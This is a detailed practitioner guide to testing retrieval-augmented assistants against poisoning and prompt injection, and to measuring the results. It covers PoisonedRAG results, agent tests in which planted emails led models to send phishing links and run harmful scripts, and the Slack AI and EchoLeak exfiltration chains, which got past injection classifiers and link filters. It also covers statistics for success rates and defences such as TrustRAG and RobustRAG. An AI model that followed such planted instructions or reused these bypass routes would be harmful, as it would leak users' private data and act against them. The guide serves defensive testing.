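Red teams need two tests when they plant a fictitious fact as a marker. The first uses a marker that no genuine page contradicts, such as an invented error code, and shows only whether the model repeats retrieved text. The second uses a marker that contradicts a genuine page, to show whether planted text can override it. For example, if passwords expire after 90 days under the real policy, a marker in staging could give the limit as 75 days.

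Public facts are a poor choice for this test. Lawrence Technological University's *RAG Security* explains that what a model learned in training can override planted text when that learning strongly favours the truth. Training may have covered who runs OpenAI, but it is unlikely to have covered the help desk's password policy, so the genuine policy page may be the only thing contradicting the marker.

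A disabled tool should return a normal-looking reply, because an error message might make the assistant give up before its next step. Calls to the tool should still go through the real permission checks and approval screens, or the log will include requests that the live system would have refused. The staging network should block and record outgoing traffic, since data can leave through a chat window that loads outside content.

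A model may follow a harmless stand-in instruction but refuse a harmful one. A logged request to email a dummy address therefore shows that planted text can trigger the email tool, but not that the model would send malware.

### PoisonedRAG and later attacks

PoisonedRAG appeared in 2024, and USENIX Security published it in 2025. Zou and colleagues tested the attack on 100 questions from each of three public question sets. Each question had a short factual answer, and GPT-4 wrote a false answer that the attack tried to make the system give. The researchers planted five texts per question, the same number that the system retrieved for each question. The table gives results for the black-box version.

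| Question set | Genuine texts in the corpus | Success with PaLM 2 | Success with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 99% | 93% |
| MS-MARCO | 8.8 million | 91% | 92% |

The attack's success rate ranged from 88% to 99% across all eight models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of LLaMA-2 and Vicuna. These results are the source of the often-repeated claim that inserting five poisoned texts into a corpus of millions works about 90% of the time.

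The result is less surprising than the size of the corpus suggests, because on Natural Questions planted texts took about 4.8 of the five places, so the model received almost nothing else. When the system retrieved 50 texts, of which about a tenth were planted, the attack's success rate fell to 41%. The rate was also lower, at 52–72%, against an agent that ran its own searches and reasoned between them. Two RAG designs that check retrieved texts for relevance resisted the attack only slightly better than the basic system, which makes sense because the planted texts were relevant. The attack succeeded against these designs 73–87% of the time.

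Later attacks need fewer documents. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) report in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that PoisonedRAG's method succeeds 58% of the time with one document per question on Natural Questions and LLaMA-2-7B. Their own method matched that figure with much less added text. Researchers have also moved from planting false facts to injecting instructions, and from causing wrong answers to triggering actions such as sending email.

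The models have changed less. Chang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both released in 2024, along with open-weight models from the Qwen3, LLaMA-3 and Vicuna families. Results for models released in 2026 are scarce. Newer models might be better at detecting planted instructions, but they might also be more likely to follow them. Chang and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions were generally easier to redirect than the base versions, and that larger models were no safer. A client therefore can't infer its model's resistance from the model's age or size.

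### One text that worked and one that didn't

Chang and colleagues conclude that a single retrieved text can "consistently hijack system behavior". In their RAG tests, one planted document contained an instruction to give a fixed answer to any question. The attack succeeded nearly every time in many of the tests, which covered 11 models and 11 question sets.

Their agent results vary much more. They gave an assistant a collection of real emails from Enron, the failed energy company, and planted one email for each of ten questions. They repeated each test five times. The table shows results for their strongest version of the attack, which the system retrieved in 98–100% of cases.

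| Outcome | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the attacker's fixed answer | 16% | 4% |
| Sent an email with a phishing link | 84% | 74% |
| Sent a phishing link to every contact | 98% | 84% |
| Ran a harmful script, one agent | 2% | 22% |
| Ran a harmful script, several agents | 80% | 36% |

Retrieval was almost constant, so nearly all of this variation arose afterwards. GPT-4o tended not to follow text that looked openly harmful, but it would carry out ordinary email tasks. A team that tested only whether planted text could change an answer would have missed the 98% result and seen only the 16% one.

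Chang and colleagues suggest that the increase from 2% to 80% occurred because the agent running the script trusted another agent's request and never saw the email that prompted it. But they also adapted the planted instruction for the multi-agent system, so the architecture may not explain the whole increase.

Eric (2026), in *RAG 架構的攻擊面全解*, got the opposite result in a small practitioner test. The corpus held an invented refund policy and an invented attack page containing an injected instruction and a dummy secret. Eric ran a local copy of Gemma 4, a 2026 model, five times under each of three conditions: without the attack page, with the page indexed but not retrieved, and with the page in the prompt. In all five runs with the page in the prompt, the model gave the correct refund period, ignored the instruction and kept the secret out of its answer.

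| Design choice | Chang and colleagues | Eric |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text | One per question, with an opening tuned for retrieval | One fixed text |
| Competing text | Large public collections or a real mailbox | One page that answered the question and ranked first |
| Models | Qwen3, LLaMA-3 and Vicuna for RAG; GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for agents | Gemma 4 |
| Tools | None for RAG; email, contacts and code for agents | None |
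| Scale | 11 question sets for RAG; ten questions for agents | One question |

The tuned opening explains why Chang and colleagues' text reached the model, but probably not why the model followed it. The wording of the instruction, the model and the competing page are more likely reasons for the different results. Eric's setup placed a direct, correct answer above the attack text. It also allowed the attacker only one attempt, because Eric deliberately didn't revise the text after seeing the replies.

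Five runs are also very few. An attack that works 30% of the time would fail all five about 17% of the time. Eric claims only that reaching the model and changing its behaviour need separate verdicts, not that RAG is safe. The results also conflict less than they seem to. In the agent test closest to Eric's, planted text meant to dictate an answer failed to do so 84% of the time with GPT-4o and 96% with GPT-4o-mini.

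The help desk can find out which differences matter by changing one at a time. The team could keep the same marker and question and swap the order of the two pages, remove the genuine one, change the model or add a logging tool. If the marker works only when the genuine page is missing, the simplest fix may be to write better documentation.

Chang and colleagues also show why the team should let the system retrieve the marker instead of pasting it into the prompt. With one agent, GPT-4o-mini ran the harmful script in 4% of tests when the instruction was already in its context, and in 22–26% when the tuned versions arrived through retrieval. With several agents, the rate fell from 54% to 36–42%. Some of these differences are probably noise, since the tests used only ten questions. The extra text that helps a document rank may also change how the model reads it, so the team should measure the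 effect of the whole document.

### Slack AI, August 2024

Real products add preconditions that a laboratory test can leave out. Slack AI answers questions from the messages in a company's Slack workspace. The security company PromptArmor showed that an attacker could use Slack AI to steal data from a private channel the attacker couldn't open.

According to PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, five things had to happen:

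1. The attacker had an account in the workspace and posted an instruction in a public channel.
2. The victim had a secret, such as a password for a program, in a private channel.
3. The victim asked a question that retrieved both messages.
4. The model followed the instruction and put the secret in a link.
5. The victim clicked the link.

The victim didn't have to join the attacker's channel, because Slack AI searched every public channel. Slack AI's answer didn't cite the attacker's message in the data-theft demonstration, although it did in a related phishing demonstration.

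PromptArmor reported the problem on 14 August. Slack replied on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient and that searching public channels was intended behaviour. PromptArmor published its account on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. Slack (2024) described the circumstances as "very limited and specific", confirmed that the attacker needed an account in the same workspace, and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

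Slack didn't say what the patch changed, so customers can't tell whether Slack AI stopped retrieving such messages, following the instructions in them or displaying the links. PromptArmor also warned that an outsider might not need an account once Slack AI began reading uploaded files, as it did on 14 August, because an employee could unknowingly upload a poisoned PDF. PromptArmor considered this highly likely to work but hadn't tested it.

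### EchoLeak, 2025

Aim Labs, a security research group, found an attack called EchoLeak, in which an outsider could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data from an employee's session by sending one email. Unlike the attack in the Slack case, EchoLeak didn't require the attacker to have an account or the victim to click anything. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, rates the vulnerability's severity 9.3 out of 10.

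The attack still had preconditions. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) assumes that the email gets past ordinary spam filters and that the employee uses Copilot at least occasionally. Copilot then had to retrieve the email in response to one of the employee's questions, with something worth stealing in the same context. The attack was "zero-click" only in the sense that the employee didn't have to open the email or follow a link.

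Several safeguards also had to fail. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, which describes Aim Labs' own work, Ravia (2025) reports that the email got past a classifier for injected instructions, the answer got past a filter on external links, and the chat window sent the data out through a web address that Microsoft permitted. A test of the model alone would have covered only part of that chain.

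Aim Labs reported the problem in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before it was publicly disclosed in June, so customers didn't have to do anything. Ravia writes that, as far as Aim Labs knew, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack, and that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. The article also advertises Aim Labs' protective product, so its broader claim that existing guardrails don't stop such attacks deserves some caution.

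Reddy and Gujral give a second-hand account of the fix. They report that Microsoft began removing some links and embedded images from incoming external content, which blocks one way of leaking data. They add that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to keep external messages out of Copilot's context in certain situations. This makes the assistant less useful, because it can't summarise a supplier's message if it ignores outside email.

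Microsoft (2025) described its general approach that July, without naming EchoLeak. The company assumes that some injections will succeed and tries to block the harm with fixed rules, such as refusing to produce certain untrusted links. A fixed rule can guarantee that a particular route stays closed, whereas a classifier only makes an attack less likely to succeed. A team retesting a fix can therefore check directly whether a rule covers every route in scope, but a few failed attacks are weak evidence that a classifier works.

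### How permissions, tools and approval set severity

In both cases, the assistant had access to untrusted text, private data and a way to send that data out. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of data theft but not false answers.

Microsoft treats an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, and its examples are data leaks and unintended actions. Under that definition, a planted page that gives employees the wrong expiry date might not count. A client that cares about false answers should write its own definition into the scope.

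NVIDIA's red team often finds that too many people can write to a RAG system's data, with results ranging from skewed answers on one topic to the theft of a user's documents. At the help desk, each added permission would raise the severity:

| The assistant can | Stand-in for the test | Worst real consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from public IT pages | Fictitious fact | An employee follows false advice |
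| Also read the user's private files | Dummy record | Private data appears in an answer where it doesn't belong |
| Also send email | Disabled email tool | Private data leaves the company |
| Also reset accounts | Disabled reset tool | An attacker takes over an account |

Permissions limit the damage even if the model obeys every planted instruction, because an assistant can't leak HR files it can't open. Microsoft advises giving agents only the privileges a task requires and withdrawing them after each use. To test the permissions, the team can write the marker as an instruction to fetch a dummy HR record, then query the assistant from an account that isn't allowed to see that record. The log should show both the request and the refusal.

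Human approval works only if the person can recognise a bad request. In Outlook, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to send it. Microsoft also describes a system that tracks where data came from and requires approval only for actions that matter, such as showing information to someone new. The approval screen can then show that the source is untrusted.

The team can test the approval step with employees who have agreed to take part but don't know which requests are planted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that planted text makes the assistant request a password reset in 40% of the runs in which the text reaches the model. If the approval screen names the account and the source of the request, and employees approve one in ten, 4% of those runs end in a reset. If the screen says only "Allow this action?" and they approve seven in ten, 28% do. The findings should also give the 40%,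 because the help desk would face that rate if someone later switched approval off to save time.

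## Calculating success rates and writing up findings

Suppose the help desk's staging copy holds a marker that gives the password limit as 75 days instead of the real 90. The team takes 200 different questions about passwords from the assistant's logs and asks each one once. The marker reaches the model for 120 of them, and 30 of those 120 answers give the limit as 75 days. In the control run, without the marker, none do. (These numbers are invented.)

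| Rate | Calculation | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 120 ÷ 200 | 60% | 53.1% to 66.5% |
| Effect given exposure | 30 ÷ 120 | 25% | 18.1% to 33.4% |
| Overall | 30 ÷ 200 | 15% | 10.7% to 20.6% |

Multiplying the other two rates gives the overall rate, 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15. The 60% describes the search system and the 25% describes the model. If employees' questions resemble the test questions, 15% of their questions would get the false limit as an answer.

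The 15% applies only to a marker that is already in the index. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of false memories planted in AI assistants, multiplies the rates for all three stages and gives the denominator for each. For one retrieval method, it uses a rate measured with another and marks the product as approximate. A team that combines results from different tests should also mark the product as approximate.

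### Confidence intervals

The table uses Wilson score intervals. With an observed rate p, n questions and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 30 successes in 200 trials, this gives 15.7% plus or minus 4.9 points, or about 10.7% to 20.6%. In Python, the free SciPy library calculates this with `binomtest(30, 200).proportion_ci(method="wilson")`.

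The textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives a similar answer here, 10.1% to 19.9%, but it is unreliable when effects are rare. If none of 20 questions shows an effect, the textbook interval is 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies certainty that the attack never works, while Wilson's interval is 0% to 16%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared the methods on simulated tests with known true rates. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson's interval or a simple Bayesian one.

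NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) separates performance on a fixed list of questions from performance on all questions of that kind. The Wilson interval here estimates the second, assuming that the 200 questions are a fair sample of what employees ask. It doesn't correct for hand-picked questions, scoring mistakes, or differences between the staging and live corpora.

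### Why repeated runs aren't extra questions

Suppose instead that the team asks 20 questions ten times each. Three questions produce the false answer every time and the other 17 never do. The total is again 30 of 200, but the team has learned about only 20 questions. The correct interval comes from 3 of 20 and runs from 5.2% to 36.0%.

Answers to the same question tend to agree because they share its wording and usually the same retrieved chunks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains that pooling them breaks the usual standard error's assumption that answers are independent. The problem grows as the runs agree more closely. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, cites a standard formula from survey sampling called the design effect, 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of runs per question and ρ is the correlation between those runs.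 Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives roughly the number of independent answers they are equivalent to.

| Correlation ρ | Design effect for ten runs | 200 answers are worth about | Approximate 95% interval around 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 questions | 10.7% to 20.6% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 36 questions | 6.8% to 29.9% |
| 1 | 10 | 20 questions | 5.2% to 36.0% |

Repeated runs are still useful. Miller recommends averaging the runs for each question and calculating the uncertainty from those averages. In his example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, a second run cuts the variance by a third, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. After a few runs, adding new questions is a better use of the team's time. He also advises against lowering the model's temperature (the setting that controls its randomness) just to get steadier results, because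 that changes the behaviour under test.

Rephrasings of one question should also be treated as a group. The Python library *evalci* (2026) does this by resampling whole groups instead of single answers. With few groups, though, the usual corrections are unreliable. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 groups for one common method, and Bowyer and colleagues found that cluster-adjusted intervals also failed in small tests. A team with 20 questions should therefore publish the result for each question alongside any interval.

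Repeated runs can also inflate the success rate if the team counts a question as a success when any run works. *Comparison requires valid measurement* shows that an attack that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. It also reports that 83% of plain requests, with no jailbreak technique, succeeded at least once when each was sent 50 times to an older Llama model at a high temperature.

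An "at least once" rate can still be worth reporting. If a question gets a wrong answer 5% of the time and 20 employees ask it independently, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of them gets a wrong answer. Testers need to state which rate they are reporting and how many tries it allows.

### Four matched conditions

A single rate also shows little about what a defence did. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) get four answers to each question and keep the model, its settings and the attacker's target the same throughout.

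| Retrieval | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The system's normal answer | What the defence does to normal answers |
| Poisoned | What the attack achieves | What the attack still achieves |

An answer counts as a target match if it contains the attacker's target text. Under poisoned retrieval, a match is **prevented** if it appears only without the defence, and **introduced** if it appears only with the defence. The **net change** is the number prevented minus the number introduced, so a positive number means fewer matches with the defence.

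In one test, Dahal and Xiong ran the TrustRAG defence on 100 HotpotQA questions, with one planted passage per question. TrustRAG filters suspicious passages, then tries to resolve conflicts between the retrieved text and the model's internal knowledge. It prevented 20 matches and introduced 20 others, so the total stayed at 60 of 100. Comparing only the totals would miss that TrustRAG changed the result for 40 questions.

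In the clean runs, with nothing planted and no defence, 17 answers contained the target text. Fourteen of these were also among the 60 matches recorded under attack, and a team that skipped the clean runs would have wrongly credited them to the attack. The other 46 matches were new, and 45 of them went away when the researchers removed the planted passage.

With TrustRAG on, clean matches rose from 17 to 29, which can make the defence look better than it is. Poisoned matches stayed at 60, so the gap between poisoned and clean matches shrank from 43 to 31, an apparent 12-point improvement, only because the clean result got worse. Publishing all four counts, poisoned and clean with TrustRAG on and off, lets readers see this.

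### When the scoring rule changes the result

Dahal and Xiong then used a model judge, a language model that scores another model's output, to classify whether each of the same saved answers endorsed the attacker's target. The judge could also output "uncertain".

| Test on 100 HotpotQA questions | Without TrustRAG | With TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| One planted passage, target matches | 60 | 60 |
| One planted passage, endorsements | 35, plus 9 uncertain | 11, plus 10 uncertain |
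| Five planted passages, target matches | 96 | 32 |
| Five planted passages, endorsements | 77, plus 10 uncertain | 9, plus 6 uncertain |

With one planted passage, TrustRAG appeared to stop most of the attack, though it had seemed useless before. The count would still fall from 35 to 21 even if all ten uncertain answers with TrustRAG endorsed the target and none of the nine without it did.

The researchers also read the answers to all 40 questions whose target match had changed. They confirmed 16 of the 20 preventions but only 6 of the 20 introductions. In the other 14 supposed introductions, the answer mentioned the target but questioned or rejected the planted evidence.

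That leaves a net gain of ten, short of the judge's 24. The manual review left out the 40 questions whose answers contained the target both with and without TrustRAG. In some of those, TrustRAG may have turned an endorsement into a rejection, which string matching can't detect. A team that reviews only the results that changed can miss such improvements.

With five planted passages, TrustRAG prevented 65 matches and introduced one. The benefit is large under both scoring rules, so the choice of rule matters much less.

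The numbers are a poor guide to a current product. The TrustRAG results come from Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, and the judge was a July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini. Dahal and Xiong repeated the attack on two other older models but didn't rerun this comparison on them. They also adapted TrustRAG to their own test software. Each group of ten questions shared planted passages, and allowing for this, the 95% interval around the net change of zero ran from −12 to +13. The study is a good reason to use matched conditions and check the scoring, but it doesn't show how well TrustRAG would work at the help desk.

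### String matching, model judges and human review

| Method | Works best for | Counts too many effects when | Counts too few when |
|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | Unique codes and fixed phrases | The answer mentions the false claim to reject it | The answer paraphrases the claim |
| Model judge | Thousands of free-text answers | It reacts to the subject or style instead of the claim | Its instructions don't cover this kind of effect |
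| Human review | Small tests and disputed answers | The reviewer knows the marker was present and expects an effect | The reviewer can't tell that the claim is false |

String matching gives the same result every time, and it suits an invented error code that could hardly appear by chance. It works less well for the 75-day limit, because a search for "75" would find "1975" and miss "two and a half months". *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) matches whole words to avoid accidental hits, which would rule out "1975" but not "75 employees". The paper still prefers word matching to a model judge for very short answers, because judges often attributed a legitimate "yes" or "no" to an attacker.

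A stricter rule can undercount successful attacks. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) counted an attack as successful only if the answer left out the correct value, contained the attacker's value and wasn't a refusal. In a separate test with invented amendments to UK building guidance, all 18 answers repeated the false notice. The strict rule still marked many of them correct because they also contained the true value, even though a builder who reads both values may not know which to use.

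To avoid committing to one scoring rule too early, the team can record whether each answer gives the correct value, whether it gives the false value as true, and whether it refuses. Refusals need their own count because several defended systems in He's tests had very low attack success rates but refused 69–80% of the poisoned queries.

Two studies of model judges reached very different results. *ToxicRAG* compared its judge with the majority view of three researchers on 300 answers from poisoned RAG systems, and the two agreed on 285. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that four judges of harmful content did little better than chance on average. Another automatic judge had already flagged all 6,642 of its test answers, which removed most of the easy refusals. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of them harmful. Deciding whether a text is harmful also takes more interpretation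 than deciding whether it gives a particular false answer, so the *ToxicRAG* result is the better guide to a test with a fictitious fact. A team that scores injected instructions or biased advice should expect more mistakes from its judge.

The scoring method and its settings can change the measured success rate. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia et al., 2026) applied eight automatic scoring methods to the same outputs from two models and got success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. The first model appeared clearly more vulnerable under one method and the second appeared more vulnerable under another, but human labels showed little difference between them. For one judge that scored answers from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

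If people label a sample of the answers, the team can correct for the judge's errors. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives the rate that a judge will report on average:

reported rate = (share of real effects it catches × true rate) + (share of other answers it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))

Suppose a judge flags 30 of the 200 help-desk answers, or 15%. In the labelled sample, the judge catches 90% of real effects and wrongly flags 5% of other answers. The true rate is then (0.15 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or about 11.8%. When effects are rare, small differences in the false-alarm rate change this result a lot. If the judge wrongly flagged 10% of other answers, the true rate would be only about 6.3%.

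The labelled sample adds its own uncertainty, so *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) builds confidence intervals that account for uncertainty from both the test answers and the sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the same correction may not suit two different models. It also may not suit the same model with and without a defence, because a defence can produce more answers that mention a false claim and reject it. The team should check the judge on answers produced with the defence and without it.

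Human review can also mislead. Wan and colleagues used a single labeller and note that someone who can't check a claim may accept an invented one as plausible. A reviewer checking help-desk answers needs a copy of the real password policy and shouldn't know which answers came from the poisoned run. Two reviewers can work separately and then discuss their disagreements. They could read 200 test answers and 200 controls in a day, so most assessments of this size don't need a model judge.

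Scorers need the complete answers. An early version of Dahal and Xiong's software saved only the first line of each final answer from the KeywordAgg defence. After they recovered the full text, KeywordAgg's target matches on HotpotQA rose from 23 to 60 with one planted passage and from 26 to 91 with five.

### A template for a finding

The general *Security Assessment Report Template* on zeltser.com has fields for a finding's status, whether the team confirmed it, and the likelihood and impact used to rate its severity. A RAG finding needs those fields and several more.

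| Field | What to write |
|---|---|
| Claim | One sentence that names the event the team measured |
| Assumptions | Who the attacker is, what they know and can do, and where the test started |
| Stage reached | Indexed, reached the model, changed an answer or triggered an action |
| Counts | Both numbers behind every rate, the control result, refusals, distinct questions, runs per question and an interval |
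| Scoring rule | What counted as an effect, who or what decided, and how the team checked those decisions |
| Configuration | Environment, corpus date, model and retriever versions, chunk size, top-k, reranker and account permissions |
| Severity | A rating for this attacker, with the likelihood and impact behind it |
| Not tested | Entry routes, attackers, topics and effects that the result doesn't cover |
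| Status | Confirmed or potential; open, fixed, accepted or retested |

The claim has to name a specific event, such as "the assistant gave employees a false password limit", because words like "protected" and "vulnerable" can mean many different things. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 118 studies of RAG defences and found that they used "protection" for very different results, from blocking a poisoned document to proving afterwards that someone had used a database.

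A finding's severity also depends on what the assistant can do, so it shouldn't be based on the success rate alone. The team can rate severity on the feasibility and impact scale it agreed with the client during scoping. The zeltser.com template treats CVSS, a standard 0-to-10 score for software vulnerabilities, as only one input to the rating.

### The same finding, written badly and well

A weak version might read:

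> The assistant is vulnerable to RAG poisoning. Our attack had a 25% success rate. Severity: critical.

The 25% excludes the 80 questions for which the marker never reached the model. The finding also omits who could carry out the attack, what counted as success, and whether the page had to get past a reviewer. Without these details, the owner can't repeat the test after a fix or challenge the "critical" rating.

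A sound version of the finding, with a few more invented details, could look like this:

| Field | Finding |
|---|---|
| Claim | A false sentence on a wiki page changed the assistant's answers about password expiry. |
| Assumptions | The attacker is an employee who can add a wiki page and knows the topic, but not how colleagues word their questions. The owner placed our page directly in the index. |
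| Stage reached | Changed an answer. This assistant can't take actions. |
| Counts | The page reached the model for 120 of 200 questions (60%). Of those 120 answers, 30 (25%) gave the false limit. That is 15% of all questions (95% Wilson interval 10.7% to 20.6%). Without the page, no answer did. The assistant declined four questions with the page and three without it. We took 200 different questions from the logs and asked each once per condition. |
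| Scoring rule | The answer had to give 75 days as the current limit; mentioning the figure to reject it didn't count. Two reviewers read all 400 answers without knowing which run they came from. They disagreed on six and settled those by discussion. |
| Configuration | Staging copy with the full corpus of 2 November, hybrid search, a reranker, a top-k of five and an ordinary employee's account. The appendix lists software versions and chunk settings. |
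| Severity | Medium. Every employee can edit the wiki, and a false password-reset address could expose passwords. We haven't shown that the model would repeat such an address. |
| Not tested | Whether a reviewer would stop the page, what an outsider could do, other topics, injected instructions, or several planted pages at once. |
| Status | Confirmed in staging; open. |

The severity entry separates the harm the team worries about from the harmless effect it measured. If the client wants a firmer rating, the team can rerun the test in staging with an invented address that leads nowhere.

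The same template works when no answers change. If none of the 120 exposed answers had changed, the finding would give 0 of 120, with an interval from 0% to 3.1%. The owner would know that the page had reached the model and that this text hadn't worked, though the text may have been weak. Liu and colleagues describe a test of a defence against recovering clinical notes from deleted vectors, in which the attack recovered almost nothing even without the defence.

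## Judging whether a defence works

A useless defence can look effective if the test uses a weak attack or ignores the genuine documents the defence blocks, so published results need careful reading. Of the 118 studies of RAG defences that Liu and colleagues reviewed, 108 reported an improvement. The people who built a defence had almost always tested it themselves, and 72 of the studies gave single figures with no confidence intervals, repeat runs or statistical tests.

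### Defences by stage

| Stage | What the defence does | Main cost | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source control and provenance | Admits documents only from approved people and sources | New pages appear later, and someone has to run the approvals | False text from a trusted account |
| Retrieval-time filtering | Removes suspicious passages before the model reads them | Lost genuine passages and slower answers | Planted text that resembles genuine text |
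| Isolation during answering | Gets an answer from each passage separately, then combines them | Extra model calls | Planted passages that outnumber the useful genuine ones |
| Limits on tools | Restricts what the assistant can read, send or change | A less capable assistant, or more approvals | False answers |
| Detection after the event | Traces a reported wrong answer to the text behind it | Logging and investigation | Any harm done before someone reports it |

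### Controlling sources

Source control relies on the write permissions and reviews that the team tests at the insertion stage, and it delays new documents. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, compared two policies for a system that takes in documents continuously. When the system checked each document before showing it, genuine documents took 6.3 seconds to appear. When it showed documents first and checked them afterwards, both genuine and poisoned ones appeared within 3 milliseconds. A help desk can easily wait six seconds, so it has no reason to show a page before checking it.

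A compromise is to show new content immediately but hide it if the check hasn't finished by a deadline. When the checker was overloaded, the deadline cut the median number of poisoned retrievals from 34 to 7. The deadline doesn't help if the checker wrongly approves a poisoned page, because the page stays visible.

Provenance records show where a document came from, not whether it is true. Xu and colleagues cite a test in which an insider with valid signing credentials succeeded as often as an attacker facing no defence. One tested filter admitted only documents on a list of known file fingerprints. It kept every chunk of an unlisted document out of the prompt, but it didn't cover the graph of facts that the system also built from its documents. In a test with unlisted amendments, their wording still reached the prompt for 14 of 16 measurable items. The filter also couldn't distinguish a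 poisoned new document from a genuine amendment, and new amendments are what users of building regulations need most.

Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, found that screening text at ingestion can't reliably separate coordinated poisoning from a legitimate batch of specialist pages. Their best classifier caught 4.2% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, while a detector that also used information from users' queries caught all of them at the same false-positive rate. This limit on text screening doesn't apply to checks on who supplied a document.

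### Filtering retrieved passages

A retrieval-time filter removes suspicious-looking passages from those found for a question. Some filters score each passage separately, and others check whether passages resemble or contradict each other.

Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, timed several published filters on an ordinary processor. The fastest filter that compares retrieved passages with each other took about 19 milliseconds per question, while one that checks them for contradictions took more than seven seconds. The filters also varied widely in how many genuine passages they removed, and even a single filter's results differed between collections. TrustRAG's first stage wrongly removed 1.4% of clean passages from a medical collection and 66.5% from a financial one, so a buyer can't rely on a false-positive rate measured on someone else's documents.

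### RobustRAG and its certified bound

RobustRAG limits how much any one passage can affect the answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, call the method isolate-then-aggregate. The system splits the retrieved passages into groups, usually of one passage each, has the model answer the question from each group separately, and combines the answers in a way that limits the influence of each.

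For multiple-choice questions, the defence takes a vote. For short written answers, one version extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and keeps the common ones. It then asks the model to write a final answer from those keywords alone. Another version combines the model's word-by-word predictions from the separate passages.

The voting version shows how the certificate works. Suppose the help desk retrieves ten passages, and an attacker plants one that pushes out the lowest-ranked, leaving nine genuine passages. The answer is safe if it leads the runner-up among those nine by more votes than there are planted passages, because each planted passage can add only one vote to the runner-up.

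| Votes from the nine genuine passages | Lead | Worst result after one planted vote | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days: 6; 60 days: 1; no answer: 2 | 5 | 6 to 2 | Yes |
| 90 days: 2; 60 days: 1; no answer: 6 | 1 | 2 to 2 | No |

Certified accuracy is the share of test questions whose answers stay correct whatever the attacker writes. Xiang and colleagues measured it using two small models and 100 questions per set, with one of the ten passages planted by the attacker.

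| Test | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, RealtimeQA | 78–81% | 69–71% |
| Short answers, RealtimeQA | 61–71% | 31–38% |
| Short answers, Natural Questions | 53–62% | 26–36% |

RobustRAG's certified accuracy of 38% is the share of questions it is guaranteed to answer correctly whatever text the planted passage contains, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. Failed attacks can't establish such a guarantee, however many are tried. Attacks don't necessarily succeed on the other 62% of questions. On the same question set and model, RobustRAG answered 72% correctly under each of two real attacks.

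The certified guarantee covers only a set number of planted passages, and it falls to zero when five of the ten are planted. The limit applies to passages rather than documents, so one long planted wiki page split into four chunks could count as four. The figures in the table also assume that the attacker adds passages, so they don't cover an employee who edits the top-ranked page, which the paper analyses separately.

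Voting works only if useful genuine passages outnumber the planted ones, so it can't protect a topic, such as the help desk's new door-entry system, that has only one genuine source. It is also better suited to questions that one passage can answer. If the answer requires a fact from each of two pages, a model that processes them separately may not find it.

RobustRAG also doesn't issue a certificate with each live answer. The calculation requires clean passages and the correct answer, so the owner can run it only on test questions. An employee who asks about passwords can't know whether that question would be among the certified 38%.

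RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) considers RobustRAG and TrustRAG too slow for real-time use on small devices because of their extra model calls. A help desk whose answers take half a second could probably accept the delay.

### Limiting tools and access

Limits on tools restrict what the assistant can do after the model has accepted planted text. The owner can remove the email tool, let the assistant reset only the account of the person who is asking, or require approval for each reset. These limits make the assistant less convenient, and the main remaining risk is that it still gives false answers.

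Access limits work best when applied before the search. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which systems that searched first and checked permissions afterwards exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. In other studies, enforcing permissions inside the database eliminated leaks between customers.

### Tracing a wrong answer

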